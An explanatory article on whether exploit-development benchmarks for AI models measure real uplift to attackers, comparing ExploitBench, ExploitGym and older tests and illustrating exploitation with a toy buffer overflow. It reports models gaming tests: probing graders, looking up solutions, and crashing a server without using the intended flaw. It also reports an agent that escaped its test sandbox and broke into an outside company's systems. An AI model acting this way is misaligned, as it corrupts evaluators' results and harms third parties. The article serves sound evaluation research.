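# Do exploit-development tests of AI models measure real uplift to attackers?

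## What is an exploit-development task, and what would uplift mean?

An exploit-development task is a test in which an AI model receives software with a known security flaw and has to turn that flaw into a working attack. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take part in such tests, and governments run their own cyber tests, notably through the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). They use the results to judge how much a model would help someone break into real computers. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with access to AI than with the tools they would otherwise have.

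A score on an exploit-development test records what a model did under one set of test conditions, while uplift is a change in what some person or group can do. Knowing what these tasks require of a model helps in judging how well its score predicts uplift.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

A hypothetical library kiosk, far simpler than any real system, asks visitors for their first name and prints a greeting. Its program sets aside sixteen memory cells for the name, with one letter per cell. The seventeenth cell holds the address of the instruction the program will run after the greeting. The programmer forgot to make the program check the name's length. That omission is the vulnerability, and it can have no effect for years because hardly anyone has a first name longer than sixteen letters.

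Someone types a thirty-letter name. The letters run past the sixteenth cell and overwrite the address in the seventeenth. When the greeting ends, the program tries to fetch its next instruction from an address made of those letters, where there is nothing to run, and crashes. The name is a proof of concept, an input that shows the flaw can be triggered. So far, the person who typed it can only crash the program.

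An attacker can try names of different lengths to learn which letters overwrite the stored address, and then put a chosen value there. Security researchers call a partial capability like this a primitive. It is little use to someone who does not know which value to choose, and modern operating systems make that hard to know. They use a defence called address space layout randomisation (ASLR), which places the parts of a program at random positions in memory each time it starts, so an address that worked in one run is no use in the next.

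ASLR is one of several standard defences, or mitigations. Another, the stack canary, puts a secret value beside the stored address so that the program can detect an overwrite and stop. A sandbox isolates part of a system so that damage inside it does not spread. The kiosk has only ASLR, and to get past it the attacker needs a second primitive, one that reads memory. Suppose the printing routine also lacks a length check, and after a name of exactly sixteen letters it prints the next cell as well. The screen then shows an address, which the attacker can use to work out where everything else is in memory. These locations stay the same until the kiosk restarts. The attacker can then put the right value in the seventeenth cell to make the program continue from a point they choose. The inputs that give the attacker this control make up the exploit.

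Real exploits can take many more steps than this, but the order is similar. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) describes it as a ladder on which each step requires different reasoning and technical skills. The gap between the crash and the later steps matters most for measurement. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that a proof of concept establishes only that a bug is reachable or reproducible, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Some older tests nonetheless counted a crash as success. Among the newer ones, *ExploitBench* grades each step separately, and *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) requires the model to run code with privileges it should not have. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) stops at primitives. Its 45 tasks, built from 40 publicly catalogued flaws in the Linux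 and Windows kernels, do not ask for a full takeover. A statement that a model "exploited" some percentage of flaws therefore means little unless the reader knows which step the test counted as success.

Finding a flaw is a separate job from writing an exploit for it. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is a zero-day, and discovering one can take expert analysts months, according to *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025). A flaw that somebody has already disclosed or patched is an N-day. Exploit-development tests mostly use N-days and give the model some description of the flaw, so they don't measure its ability to find one. Writing an N-day exploit still takes work, and the result is still useful to attackers because many machines go unpatched for a long time. Google offers 10,000 dollars to the first researcher who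 submits a working exploit against the deployed version of V8, the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser, even when the flaw is an N-day.

### Why a model has no single score

A language model by itself only produces text. To attack a computer system, it needs a program, called a scaffold or harness, that passes its commands to a computer and returns the results. The scaffold supplies tools and keeps track of earlier steps, and it may add planning, retries, or several copies of the model that criticise one another. The model also receives a system prompt, standing instructions that set its role, permissions and working habits. Some testers fine-tune the model, which means training it a little more, either to make it stop refusing hacking requests or to make it better at hacking.

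Elicitation is the effort to bring out what a model can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, and choosing the best of several answers. It also reports that research has found gains from elicitation comparable to those from using five to twenty times as much computing power in training. So the choice of set-up can matter as much as the choice between two generations of a model.

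One can write the dependence down. For a fixed collection of tasks, with fixed defences on the target,

score = f(weights, prompt, scaffold, budget, information)

where f gives the share of tasks the model solves. The weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and fine-tuning changes them. The budget covers time, the amount of text the model may process, and the number of attempts. The information is whatever the testers hand over about the flaw. Wang and colleagues, for instance, can supply or withhold a written description, an input that triggers the flaw and the patch that repairs it, each independently of the others. The weights alone do not determine the value of f, and "the model's score" is shorthand for a score at one setting of the other four.

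The number of attempts shows how much room this leaves. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving any task in a single attempt, and that attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − 0.1)^k

If a model succeeds in 10 per cent of single attempts, and attempts are independent, it has about a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten. The gain is usually smaller in practice, because a model that misreads a flaw once may well misread it again. Even so, a laboratory that allows one attempt could report 10 per cent, and one that allows ten could report well over 40 for the same model, without either having made a mistake. AISI's *More compute, more capability* therefore treats capability as a curve over the computing budget. A score taken while the curve is still rising is a lower bound,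 and a failure may mean only that the budget was too small.

The right set-up for a test depends on what the testers want to know. To compare models, Lee and Brumley run each as a bare model, with the same prompt template, the same six tools and the same limit on turns, so that differences in the results come from the models and not from the programs around them. This is sensible, but attackers have no reason to stick to that set-up, and a uniform prompt may suit one model better than another. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the government institutes behind the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, notes that a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about what the model could do with a better one. It also warns that testers who adjust their prompts on the same tasks they later report can fit the set-up to the test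 and overstate the model's ability.

The value of f that matters for judging danger is the highest one a particular attacker can reach, and this differs between attackers. An intelligence service can build elaborate scaffolds and run them for weeks, which a teenager with a subscription probably cannot do. AISI similarly distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and the computing power they can afford.

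### Uplift is a subtraction

Uplift has the following form:

uplift = (chance of success with AI) − (chance of success with the best alternative)

Both terms refer to the same attacker, with the same goal and deadline. The result can be negative if a model's bad advice wastes the attacker's time.

Uplift is the harder term to define. The UK institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, described uplift evaluations as a comparison with existing tools such as internet search. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) adds public documents and ordinary software to the baseline. An attacker may also have collections of published exploits, a colleague who knows the subject, money to hire an expert, or other AI models. Somebody without access to the newest model will often use last year's, so the uplift from AI in general can be large while the uplift from one more model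 is small. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much that model adds to what attackers already have, while a hospital deciding how fast to install patches should consider the uplift from AI in general.

People do not always use "uplift" to mean this subtraction. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents several conflicting uses: any increase in human performance from AI access, help to bad actors in particular, and, in some OpenAI documents, a change in performance from one model version to the next, which does not involve an attacker. The paper proposes a template for uplift claims that specifies the people studied, the AI access they had, the outcome, the size of the effect, the alternative used for comparison and the time period. The claim "Model X provides uplift in exploit development" omits nearly all of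 these details.

Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio to a difference. They divide the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so 1 means no effect and 5 means a fivefold gain. This makes studies with different units easier to compare, but it can exaggerate small changes. A rise from 0.1 to 1 per cent is a tenfold gain but adds less than one percentage point, whereas a rise from 40 to 80 per cent is a twofold gain and adds forty points. If people without AI never succeed, the ratio becomes infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that AI has made a new group capable of the task. That is reasonable in principle, but in a small trial one lucky participant is enough to make the ratio infinite. The difference is therefore safer to use, preferably alongside the two figures used to calculate it.

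A model's test score can differ greatly from the uplift it gives attackers, as an invented example shows. A criminal group without an exploit specialist considers two kinds of target. The first is old office servers with well-known flaws, for which anyone can download tested exploits. The second is modern browsers with ten recently patched flaws, for which nobody has published an exploit. The group needs a working exploit for only one of the ten before users install the patches.

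| Invented figures | Old servers | Recent browser flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Model's test score on such flaws | 80% | 10% |
| Group's chance of success without the model | 85% | 2% |
| Group's chance of success with the model | 88% | 65% |
| Uplift | 3 points | 63 points |

The model scores well on the servers but adds little there, because a download does the same job. It fails nine times out of ten on the browsers, but the group can try it on all ten flaws, which gives a 65 per cent chance of at least one success by the formula above (again assuming independence). Ranking the two cases by test score would therefore put the less dangerous one first.

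Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that uplift studies measure three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. Uplift is the difference between how people perform with AI and how they perform alone, but an exploit-development test measures AI alone. Its score may still be good evidence of how people perform with AI when the attacker does little more than start the AI.

### Help for whom, and with what?

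Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish capability uplift, which puts sophisticated attacks within reach of more people, from throughput uplift, which makes attacks faster and more numerous. They treat new risks from autonomous systems as a separate category. Capability uplift needs to be divided further, between novices and experts, because the two groups start from such different baselines.

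A novice who has never written an exploit could in theory gain a great deal from a model's help, but may not know what to ask or may fail to notice a wrong answer. An expert would often have succeeded without help, so the benefit may be solving the hardest cases, saving hours, or turning an exploit that works occasionally into one that works every time. Cheng and colleagues note that reliability matters a lot in practice because an attacker may get only one attempt. A trial that records only whether participants finished would miss most of the benefit to experts.

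The same speedup can look like no uplift or total uplift, depending on the deadline. In another invented case, an expert needs twenty days to build an exploit alone and five with AI. Over two months, the expert is almost certain to produce at least one exploit either way, so AI appears to make no difference by that measure, even though the number of exploits rises from three to twelve. If the target will install the patch in ten days, the expert fails without AI and succeeds with it. For N-days, a short deadline like this is often the realistic case.

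Under full autonomy, the person supplies a goal and perhaps money, and the model does the rest. This is where a test score best indicates whether an attacker would succeed. Whether people use AI as an adviser or as an agent that acts by itself also matters a great deal. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), which reports a RAND trial with 2025 chatbots, found generally insignificant gains in completed attacks. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models working as agents solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance. Both the models and the mode of use had changed, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

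Each of these kinds of help covers only part of an attack. Besides building the exploit, an attacker has to choose a target, deliver the exploit, stay hidden and do something profitable or damaging once inside. Rodriguez and colleagues ask how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes, and how easily an attacker can repeat it on a large scale. Making exploits easier to build helps a group that lacks only an exploit far more than one whose main difficulty is avoiding detection.

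### Two doubts about the scores

Even for an attacker held back by a lack of exploits, there are two reasons to hesitate before treating a test score as a sign of uplift.

The score may depend more on the test set-up than on the model. If a different system prompt, a better scaffold or a larger budget changes the score a lot, the test may understate what attackers could do with the model because the testers tried less hard than an attacker would, or overstate it because the testers were specialists with tools and money that few attackers have. Experiments are needed to measure the size of this error.

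The score may also reflect recall. There is usually public text about an N-day, such as the patch, the bug report, conference talks and sometimes a complete exploit, and the model may have trained on it. A model that has read a solution to the kiosk problem can reproduce it without being able to handle the next kiosk, where the cells are in a different order. Researchers call this contamination, a term that also covers solutions a model finds during the test, for example by searching online. A contaminated score overstates how well the model would do on a flaw nobody has written about.

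## How do the tests work, and what does a pass prove?

In May 2026 two research groups published the exploit-development tests whose results Anthropic and OpenAI now report for their new models. ExploitBench, by Lee and Brumley, covers 41 flaws in one program and records how far a model gets with each. ExploitGym, by Wang and colleagues, has 898 tasks from many programs and records whether the model broke in. The strongest model on ExploitGym at the time scored 25, 17 or 5 per cent, depending on what counts as success and whether the target's defences are on, so any one of these figures alone could easily mislead a reader about what the model can do.

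### ExploitBench: how far does a model get?

All 41 flaws are in V8, the JavaScript engine used by Chrome, Microsoft Edge and many other programs. Lee and Brumley chose it because it is widely used and very hard to attack. They keep every defence that V8 ships with turned on, including ASLR, stack canaries and the heap sandbox. The heap sandbox isolates the memory that holds a page's JavaScript objects, so an attacker who corrupts one still can't access the rest of the program.

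For each flaw, the model receives the V8 source code from just before the fix, compiled copies of V8, debugging tools, a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it. It does not receive an input that triggers the flaw, though many of the patches come with a test that goes part of the way toward triggering it. The model can run commands, rebuild V8 to see more of what happens inside it, and submit any number of attempts for grading. It has 300 turns, each made up of one round of thinking followed by one use of a tool. Each model gets three separate runs at each flaw.

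The grader checks for 16 capabilities, or flags, grouped into five tiers, from tier 5 (easiest) to tier 1 (hardest). For each model, the table gives the number of flaws, out of 41, on which at least one of three runs reached each tier. Only selected partners could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were open to the public.

| Tier | What the model has to do | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
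|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (2 flags) | Run the code that the patch changed | 41 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 (3 flags) | Make the flawed version crash, or otherwise behave differently from the repaired one | 37 | 27 | 23 |
| 3 (4 flags) | Locate, forge, read or overwrite things inside the heap sandbox | 35 | 13 | 16 |
| 2 (5 flags) | Read or write memory outside the heap sandbox, or learn where parts of the program are | 21 | 2 | 0 |
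| 1 (first flag) | Redirect the program to a chosen place | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (second flag) | Run the attacker's own code | 18 | 0 | 0 |

These results come from the main arm, which tests bare models. Lee and Brumley also tried coaching messages and, for GPT-5.5, OpenAI's agent software. With that software, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code.

At the top tier of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored zero. Had the test stopped at tier 4, as many older tests do, their scores would have been 90 and 66 per cent, and both models would have seemed good at exploit development, with one somewhat better. The gap between them widens from 10 flaws at tier 4 to 22 at tier 3. The next step, escaping the heap sandbox, stopped the public models almost completely. Several of these could do useful things inside the sandbox, but only GPT-5.5 escaped it, on two flaws.

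The 44 per cent also depends on counting a flaw as solved if any of the three runs solved it. For the typical flaw among the 18 that Mythos Preview solved, two of the three runs succeeded. If the average is also close to two in three, a single run would have solved a little under 30 per cent of all the flaws tested.

News reports often give a higher figure. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* put Mythos Preview at 21 of 41 flaws, with occasional human hints. Cheng and colleagues explain that the 21 combines the main runs with the coached ones. The program that runs the test, not a person, sends the coaching messages, for instance when a model hasn't submitted anything for fifty turns.

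### Why the grader uses random numbers

A model's report that it has written an exploit can be false, so Lee and Brumley use an automated grader instead of a human or AI judge. For tier 4, the grader runs the model's input on the flawed version of V8 and on the repaired one, and gives credit only if the two behave differently. For the memory capabilities, it writes a random number somewhere in memory, passes the location to the model's code, and checks whether the code returns the same number. To earn the last flag, the exploit has to change the name of the program's main thread to a random one the grader has just generated, which no ordinary JavaScript command can do.

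The grader runs each challenge three times, arranging memory differently each time, and the model must pass all three rounds. An exploit with one fixed memory address written into it would therefore fail. In a review of 615 runs, Lee and Brumley found 429 submissions with such an address, none of which earned credit. They also found 19 cases in which a model tried, without success, to inspect the grader or obtain extra privileges on the test machine.

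A pass at the highest level is strong evidence that the model built an exploit that works repeatedly on that version of V8. A failure is weaker evidence that the model can't build a useful exploit, because one that works in only one round out of three gets no credit, though an attacker with many targets might still find it useful.

It is less certain that each pass came from the flaw in the task. Lee and Brumley say their checks make a separate judge unnecessary. This is convincing for tier 4, where the repaired version has to behave differently. But the higher-tier challenges they describe run on the flawed version, and it is not clear what would stop a model from using a different flaw in the same old copy of V8. ExploitGym's results suggest that models often do this when they can.

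### ExploitGym: can the model steal the secret?

For ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues took 520 tasks from ordinary programs, such as the video tool FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 come from V8 and 193 from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The model receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, but by default not the patch. It therefore has to work out the cause of a known crash, whereas in ExploitBench it is given the cause and has to trigger the crash itself.

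The target runs in a separate, sealed-off system that contains a freshly generated secret string, stored where ordinary users can't read it. To read the string, the model has to run code with privileges it should not have. Hacking competitions call such strings flags, so ExploitGym reports its results as flags captured. These are unrelated to ExploitBench's 16 flags. The model gets one run of up to two hours at each task, and during that run it can reset the target and try again any number of times.

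A captured secret proves that the model broke in, but not which flaw it used. An old version of a large program usually has several flaws, and the one in the task may not be the easiest to use. Wang and colleagues therefore added a judge, an AI agent that reads the full record of the run and decides whether the exploit used the flaw in the task. The judge also rejects exploits that just reproduce a public one. Only runs that pass both checks count as successes.

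The researchers did the main runs with the defences off and, under special agreements with the developers, with the usual safety filters off as well. They then turned on standard defences and reran each model on the tasks it had solved. These defences were ASLR and stack canaries for ordinary programs, ASLR and the heap sandbox for V8, and two comparable protections for the kernel. The table shows five of the seven models.

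| Model | Captured the secret | Also used the intended flaw | Succeeded again with defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |

Mythos Preview captures 8 per cent more secrets than GPT-5.5, has 31 per cent more successes using the intended flaw, and solves more than twice as many tasks with the defences on. The two models can therefore look nearly equal or very unequal in the same experiment, depending on the measure.

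The ranking also changes with the type of target. Of Mythos Preview's 45 successes against defended targets, 25 were in ordinary programs, 17 in V8 and three in the kernel. GPT-5.5 had ten in ordinary programs, three in V8 and eight in the kernel. Kernel exploits are harder than most, because other processes disturb the memory the attacker is trying to arrange and a failed attempt leaves few clues. GPT-5.5 still did better on them than Mythos Preview, and it also led when the defences were removed, with 22 kernel successes against 12.

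### Does it matter which flaw the model used?

Mythos Preview used a flaw other than the one in the task in 69 of its break-ins, and GPT-5.5 did so in 90. Wang and colleagues read some of the records and found that the model had usually noticed a more useful flaw close to the intended one and switched to it. In a few cases, it had concluded that the intended flaw would not work and searched for a new one elsewhere in the program.

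An attacker who wants to get into a particular machine can use any working flaw, so the 226 may be the better guide to how useful Mythos Preview would be to them. It is a worse measure of exploit development, though. Some of the other flaws may be easy to exploit and well known, and a model may have read about them, since the programs are old versions. The 157 is a narrower measure of whether the model can build an exploit for a given flaw. A defender who has just received a bug report needs to know that to judge how urgent the report is.

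The count of 157 depends on the judge's accuracy. Two of the researchers independently labelled a sample of successful runs by hand, which gave 58 usable cases. A judge based on GPT-5.5 agreed with them on all 58. A judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. Of the 28 cases it should have rejected, it accepted two, both exploits for unrelated flaws. For most models the researchers used both judges and settled disagreements themselves, but the Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 experiments, which Anthropic ran, used only the Claude judge. If that judge made mistakes at the same rate there, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would be wrong. The sample is small, but an error of that size would not change the overall result.

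### Reading the defences-on figure

The fall from 157 to 45 shows that ordinary defences still stop most of these exploits. In one example from Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 received a V8 flaw whose triggering input crashed a special debugging version of the program but caused nothing worse than an error message in the normal version. The model turned this flaw into full code execution with the defences off, but could not do so once they were back on.

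With defences on, Mythos Preview could well have solved more than 45 of the 898 tasks if the researchers had run all of them or allowed several attempts at each. They re-ran only the tasks it had already solved without defences, once each, and a model that misses a task on one run may solve it on the next. But the test also leaves out some defences that a real target would have. Chrome keeps its web pages inside a further sandbox, which neither ExploitGym nor ExploitBench includes. Cheng and colleagues compare code execution in V8 to taking control of one browser tab.

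Another problem with the percentages is that nobody knows how many of the 898 tasks can be solved. Some flaws can only cause a crash, and Wang and colleagues don't have a known exploit for every task. All their runs together, including some longer ones, solved 239 different tasks. If those were the only solvable ones, Mythos Preview's success rate would be 66 per cent instead of 17. The true success rate on solvable tasks must lie between those figures, and it could be close to either.

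With the heap sandbox on, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 44 per cent of the V8 flaws in ExploitBench but 9 per cent (17 of 185) of those in ExploitGym. The tests differed in almost everything except the model, which helps to explain the gap. ExploitBench supplied the patch, allowed three runs, and took its flaws from a public tracker of V8 exploits, so many of them were probably known to be usable. ExploitGym withheld the patch, allowed one run, and included many crashes that an automatic bug-finding program had reported. In ExploitGym, models did better on V8 flaws that people had reported, which tend to be more serious.

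The two tests also accept different evidence of code execution. ExploitGym accepts any route that leads to the secret, while ExploitBench requires code to run in the same part of the program that a web page would have to attack. Mythos Preview scored higher on ExploitBench despite this stricter check. The selection of flaws, the patch and the extra runs must have outweighed it, although the published results don't separate their effects.

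Neither test covers everything that an attacker has to do with an exploit once it works. Lee and Brumley leave out the work of turning a working exploit into something that does damage and avoids detection, and they don't test exploits on machines whose exact software version the attacker doesn't know. They warn against reading their scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed. The choice of targets also limits the results. ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android. Brumley told Infosecurity Magazine (*Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits*) that results on Chrome might not carry over to web applications, which are usually easier targets but need different skills.

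### When a crash counts as success

CyberGym, which members of the ExploitGym group released in 2025, contains 1,507 flaws from 188 software projects. The model reads a description of a flaw and has to write an input that triggers it. SEC-bench includes a similar test with three possible levels of help: the code alone, the code and a description, or the code, a description and a crash report. Its published rankings use the level with the most help. Both tests end once the model triggers the flaw, and the harder part of ExploitBench starts after that point.

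Most of ExploitGym's ordinary programs came from CyberGym's collection, so one can compare the two kinds of success on similar material. LLM Stats, a site that collects test results, lists Mythos Preview at 83.1 per cent on CyberGym. In ExploitGym, the same model built a working exploit for 107 of the 520 flaws in ordinary programs (21 per cent), and for 25 of them (5 per cent) with the defences on. The two sets of flaws are not identical, and some of those in ExploitGym may have no exploit, but treating the CyberGym score as a measure of exploit development would still overstate the model's success by a factor of four, or about seventeen against defended targets.

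A crash in these tests can be even less of an achievement than it sounds, because the testers usually build the program with a sanitizer, a debugging aid that halts it at the first memory error. Without the sanitizer, the same error might have no visible effect. Wang and colleagues took programs from CyberGym and had to rebuild them all without sanitizers, because an attacker can't exploit a memory error if the program halts as soon as it occurs.

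Counting crashes can also make a flaw look safer than it is. V8 contains a compiler that translates JavaScript into faster machine code while a page is running. Lee and Brumley found that flaws in this compiler rarely caused a crash, because the compiler produced the wrong code and kept running. Three of the 18 flaws that Mythos Preview fully exploited were in or close to this part of V8. A defender who sorts bug reports by whether a model can make the program crash would probably give such flaws the lowest priority.

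Anthropic's own Firefox test sits between the crash tests and ExploitBench. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), it uses 50 known flaws in the JavaScript engine of Firefox 147 and gives each model five attempts at each flaw. The model starts from a crash that someone else has found and has to reach code execution, with the browser's sandbox and several other defences removed. Mythos Preview succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts, or 72.4 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in two. This is a real jump in skill between the two models, but the 72.4 per cent is a share of attempts, measured on a browser without its main protections, so comparing it with ExploitBench's 44 per cent doesn't show which browser is easier to attack.

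### Passing without the skill

A test can define success well and still record a pass that the model didn't earn. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched for such cases in the transcripts of its own past tests, which record everything a model wrote and every command it ran. An AI tool reviewed the transcripts, and people then checked the successful attempts it flagged.

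Some models have looked up answers during tests. Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and contestants have published solutions to many of them. CAISI identified three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 found a solution online, and one in which o3, an earlier OpenAI model, did the same. In one case, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough, searched it for the secret string and submitted what it found. CAISI also discovered that it had left a solution in a configuration file that models could open.

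Other models caused the right effect without using the intended flaw. CVE-Bench asks for an exploit of a known flaw in a web application, and its grader checks the target for a particular result, such as a new file or a server that stops responding. In one task, GPT-4o was supposed to send a request built to trap the server in an endless loop. Instead it flooded the server with random data until it went down. This counted as a pass, although the model had not used the flaw and almost anyone can overload a weak server. CAISI found that five models had bypassed the intended flaw on at least one of its 15 tasks, and that several of them had found the same loopholes.

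CAISI says successful cheating was relatively rare on most of its tests. Failed attempts were far more common. Every model it examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret string, and every guess failed. The UK's AISI also reported in 2026 that models broke the rules in its cyber tests.

"Cheating" may be too strong a word for some of this, because CAISI admits in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* that its instructions were unclear. It had not told models that they couldn't look up solutions to Cybench, or that they had to use the named flaw in CVE-Bench. Under its rewritten rules, a model that brings down a CVE-Bench server without using that flaw fails, but models are allowed to download and study the target's source code, as a human researcher would. In cyber tests, CAISI now also lets models install software and visit a short list of approved websites.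 It recommends that testers give the AI reviewer the intended solution, which made its own reviewer much better at recognising unintended ones.

Blocking the internet is only a partial solution, because it makes the test less like a real attack, in which nobody would cut the model off, and because the block may fail. ExploitGym allows only package downloads and a few similar connections. In July 2026 OpenAI was running the test internally on models without their usual safeguards and with limited internet access. According to Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026), an agent found and used a zero-day in the system that handled package downloads, escaped, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to solve the test. Any correct answers obtained this way would have been useless as test results. The break-in was also far stronger evidence of the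 models' ability to attack a real target than any score on the tasks.

### Looking up an answer and remembering it

If a model looks up an answer during a test, the transcript contains the command that fetched the web page. Testers can find the command afterwards and throw out the result, or block internet access beforehand. Looking up answers can affect even a test whose tasks are newer than the model, since an answer may have gone online the week before the test.

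A model that saw the answer in training may write the right code at the first attempt without looking anything up, and the transcript will look like the work of a very good programmer. Cutting off internet access doesn't prevent this. CAISI also distinguishes between recalling a solution and looking one up. Its review dealt with lookups and loopholes, so a transcript that passes such a review can still contain a remembered solution.

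When a model passes a test by finding a published exploit online, the uplift is fairly easy to judge. Attackers search online too, so the behavior is realistic, but they could probably have found the exploit without the model. The pass therefore suggests little uplift, except perhaps some saved time. A pass based on a remembered solution is harder to interpret, because the model may have combined many texts that a search would not have brought together.

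### The newest scores

The scores from May 2026 were soon out of date. Penligent, a security company, reproduces a table that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6. It lists ExploitBench scores of 78 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5, 74.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 73.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33.7 per cent in a longer run than usual. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, the model solved about 303, compared with the 239 that all the models in the original study solved between them.

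On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached code execution on 44 per cent of the flaws, and in the version without coaching it collected an average of 9.55 of the 16 flags, or 60 per cent. Neither figure matches the 74.2 per cent in OpenAI's table, so OpenAI's number must come from different runs or a different way of counting. If it is an average over flags, this way of scoring also overstates what weaker models can do. A model could score nine out of 16, or 56 per cent, by earning every flag in tiers 5, 4 and 3, without getting out of the heap sandbox or producing a single complete exploit.

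In its more recent system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which describes how it tested them, Anthropic reports that both models match or exceed Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Mythos 5.1 also did much better on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and the Firefox test than Claude Opus 5, a July 2026 model that Anthropic avoided training on offensive cyber tasks. SecurityWeek reports that, in another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at exploiting them. A test that measured only discovery would have scored the two models close together.

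Several of the older tests can no longer separate the best models, as these scores show.

| Test | What counts as success | High score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solving a competition puzzle | 100% | Mythos Preview |
| OpenAI's internal competition set | Solving a competition puzzle | 96.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| CyberGym | Triggering a known flaw | 83.1% | Mythos Preview |
| ExploitBench | Climbing the ladder of 16 flags | 78% | Mythos 5 |
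| ExploitGym | Code execution through the intended flaw | 33.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The Cybench score comes from Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*. Once a model has solved every task, the test can't show whether the next model is better, and this has already caused confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that people who compared GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview on older tests found little difference, because both were near the maximum score. The gap became visible when ExploitBench and ExploitGym came out.

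These tests may soon be too easy to measure further progress. Constantin (2026), in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests*, quotes David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, who says that his firm's agents beat every public cyber test within four weeks. Models will probably approach the maximum score on ExploitBench first. If OpenAI's figure is an average over flags, the best model already has more than three quarters of them, and most of the rest must be in the hardest tiers. Scores on ExploitGym have more room to rise, but some of its flaws may have no exploit, so the highest achievable score may be below 100 per cent by an unknown amount. If scores stopped rising at 60 per cent, the score alone would not show whether the models had reached their limit or had solved everything that could be solved.

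## How much do system prompts and refusals change the result?

The instructions around a task can change a model's score by affecting whether the model attempts the task, how long it works before stopping, and how well it works. Only the last of these is skill, but a grader that checks for a working exploit gives the same zero whether the model refused, stopped early, or made a full attempt and failed.

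Suppose a model refuses a fifth of its tasks, gives up too early on a quarter of the rest, and solves 30 per cent of those it works on to the end. Its score is

0.8 × 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.18

or 18 per cent. A system prompt that ends the refusals and the early exits could raise the score to 30 per cent without making the model any better at writing exploits. Real results are harder to split up like this, because a model may give up mainly on the tasks it would have failed anyway.

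### Blocked by the company or refused by the model

A model may not attempt an exploit because a filter stops it or because it was trained to refuse. A filter is separate software that the company running the model can use to monitor the conversation and cut it off. Wang and colleagues turned off only the filters in the main ExploitGym runs, so any refusals there came from the models' training.

The researchers then switched OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5. In 88.2 per cent of cases, the filters blocked the model before it had used any tools. In the rest, it got through an average of 4.4 requests and examined the target, but made no progress towards an exploit. With the same weights, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 flaws with the filters off and none with them on.

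Refusals by the models themselves mattered much less. With the filters off, GPT-5.4 refused 36 of the 898 tasks and GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused 23. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks. If it had solved the refused tasks at the same rate as the others, it would have solved about two more. Even if it had solved all 36, it would have been well behind GPT-5.5.

Filters also account for nearly all the refusals in a newer test. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 430 tasks built on known flaws. Each task involved three separate requests, which were to explain a flaw, write a proof of concept and write an exploit. Five of the seven closed models, whose weights are not public, refused every request for a proof of concept or an exploit, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Across all seven, the companies' filters produced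 99.5 per cent of the refusals, counting cases where the service switched to a weaker model after a filter had triggered.

The three open-weight models, which anyone can download, together refused 15 of 3,870 requests and completed about 60 per cent of the riskier tasks that the researchers could check automatically. Opus 5.5 scored zero on those tasks because Saebo and colleagues count refusals as failures, so its score is very weak evidence of its skill. Opus 5.5 was right 78.1 per cent of the time when the filter let it answer a request to explain a flaw.

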